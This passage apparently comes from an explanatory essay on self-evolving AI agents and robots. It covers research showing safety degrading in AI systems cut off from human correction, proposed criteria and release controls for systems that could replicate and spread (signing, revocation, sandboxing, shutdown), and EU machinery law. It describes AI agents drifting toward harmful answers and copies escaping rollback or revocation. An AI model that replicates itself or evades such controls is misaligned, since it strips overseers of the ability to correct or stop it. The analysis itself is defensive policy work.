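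The argument is sound if the assumptions hold, but the word "impossible" in the paper's abstract goes too far. Wang and colleagues show that safe behaviour comes under pressure once it is rare, but not that it must become rare in every such system. They also prove that

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where π* is the human standard of safety, Θₜ is the state of the agents after t rounds, and I measures how much the state reveals about the standard. This means that isolated agents cannot gain information about what people want. It leaves open the possibility that they keep what they have. Wang and colleagues' own formal conclusion is that isolated evolution "typically" makes safety worse.

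Wang and colleagues tested two closed systems based on a small language model for 20 rounds. In the system that retrained the model, the harmfulness of its answers to manipulative requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other system, which stored memories, resistance to such requests fell more slowly, but accuracy on factual questions fell faster. Both results fit the decline that Shao and colleagues measured in self-trained models. But Wang and colleagues did not compare either system with one that received outside correction, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from isolation.

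"Isolation" here means isolation from human correction. People can correct agents while keeping them in a sandbox, so the argument supports continued human input rather than letting the agents out. Wang and colleagues suggest filtering the agents' text before they retrain on it, adding outside data, and restoring a saved version when the agents drift too far. Restoring a saved version works only if people control every copy, because restoring one computer doesn't change a copy on another.

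Some developers already design limits of this kind. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes a system for coordinating AI agents that improves itself but keeps its security checks outside the part that learns. Its judges stay fixed until a person approves a change, and the quality score that drives learning can rise by at most 0.15 per round. The process stops for human review after five rounds or three times the planned budget. The score can therefore rise by at most 0.75 before a person looks at the system, though the system's abilities might change by more than the score indicates. The developers' description of their own design is evidence that people can build such limits, but not that the limits hold under pressure.

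### When software could become a lineage

Regulators would need some way to decide which systems require these controls. Rana and Singh propose asking of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would look for five properties:

- Replication: it can create new copies or running instances of itself without a person.
- Heredity: its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
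- Variation: it can rewrite, retrain or combine versions.
- Selection: rewards, test scores, sales or survival favour some versions over others.
- Access: it can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside systems.

The first four closely follow Lewontin's conditions, with replication added, and the fifth covers where the process can take place. The Cambridge crawlers have heredity, variation and selection, but they cannot replicate and have no access to outside systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five in a limited form, since it creates new agents automatically and those agents can run commands inside a sandbox. Simply counting how many a system has would therefore barely distinguish a contained experiment from an uncontrolled system.

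Rana and Singh would also set conditions for releasing such systems. A system could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to sign every variant, be able to revoke it, run it in a sandbox, and keep independent records of its riskier actions. They would also have to show that people can still shut the system down in unfamiliar situations. A record of each version's ancestry would help them find every descendant of a faulty one.

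These conditions focus on copying and access, where stopping a population early would do the most good. But Rana and Singh propose them without data and do not say how strong each property must be before the rules apply. Revocation also requires a computer that checks the signature, so it would work for an agent on a company's own servers but not for a copy on a computer whose owner ignores the check.

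### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces an older directive on machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its rules concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase missing from its list of definitions. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* says the phrase covers AI-based safety systems without naming AI. The phrase therefore includes machines that learn, whether or not they evolve in Lewontin's sense.

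Manufacturers must assess hazards that are foreseeable when a machine goes on sale and could arise as its behaviour evolves in the way they intend. CEMA, an association of farm machinery makers, says this applies particularly to where the machine will move and which tasks it will perform. Manufacturers must also ensure that safety software records its decisions. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators what it will do and why.

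According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess a system if its self-evolving part has a safety function, such as stopping a press when somebody reaches into it. A robot that evolved a new way of walking would not need this assessment for its walking alone.

The words "foreseeable" and "intended" limit what the rules can achieve, and Eiben and colleagues worry most about changes that nobody intends or foresees. The regulation also exempts weapons, machinery for military or police use, and research machinery designed for temporary use in laboratories. The laboratory exemption would probably cover an experiment like the one in Cambridge.

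The definitions do not mention machines that reproduce, but they require a manufacturer to be a person or a legal body such as a company. A company that ran a reproduction centre and used the robots itself would probably count as the manufacturer of every one of them. It would then be responsible for the offspring and have to assess the risks of each new design, which would make unsupervised evolution slow and expensive.

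The European Union also has an AI Act, which sets separate duties for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, a 2026 amendment stopped the Act's technical duties from applying directly to machinery. An article in Social Europe criticises this change because workers could die if an AI safety system failed. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, states that the European Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, and that these should apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own rules for such products take effect on the same date, so workers will lose protection only if the Commission is late or weakens the requirements.

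The machinery rules cover the safety of each product. A population of robots could grow too large even if every robot had passed its assessment, so a daily limit on reproduction would need a separate rule.
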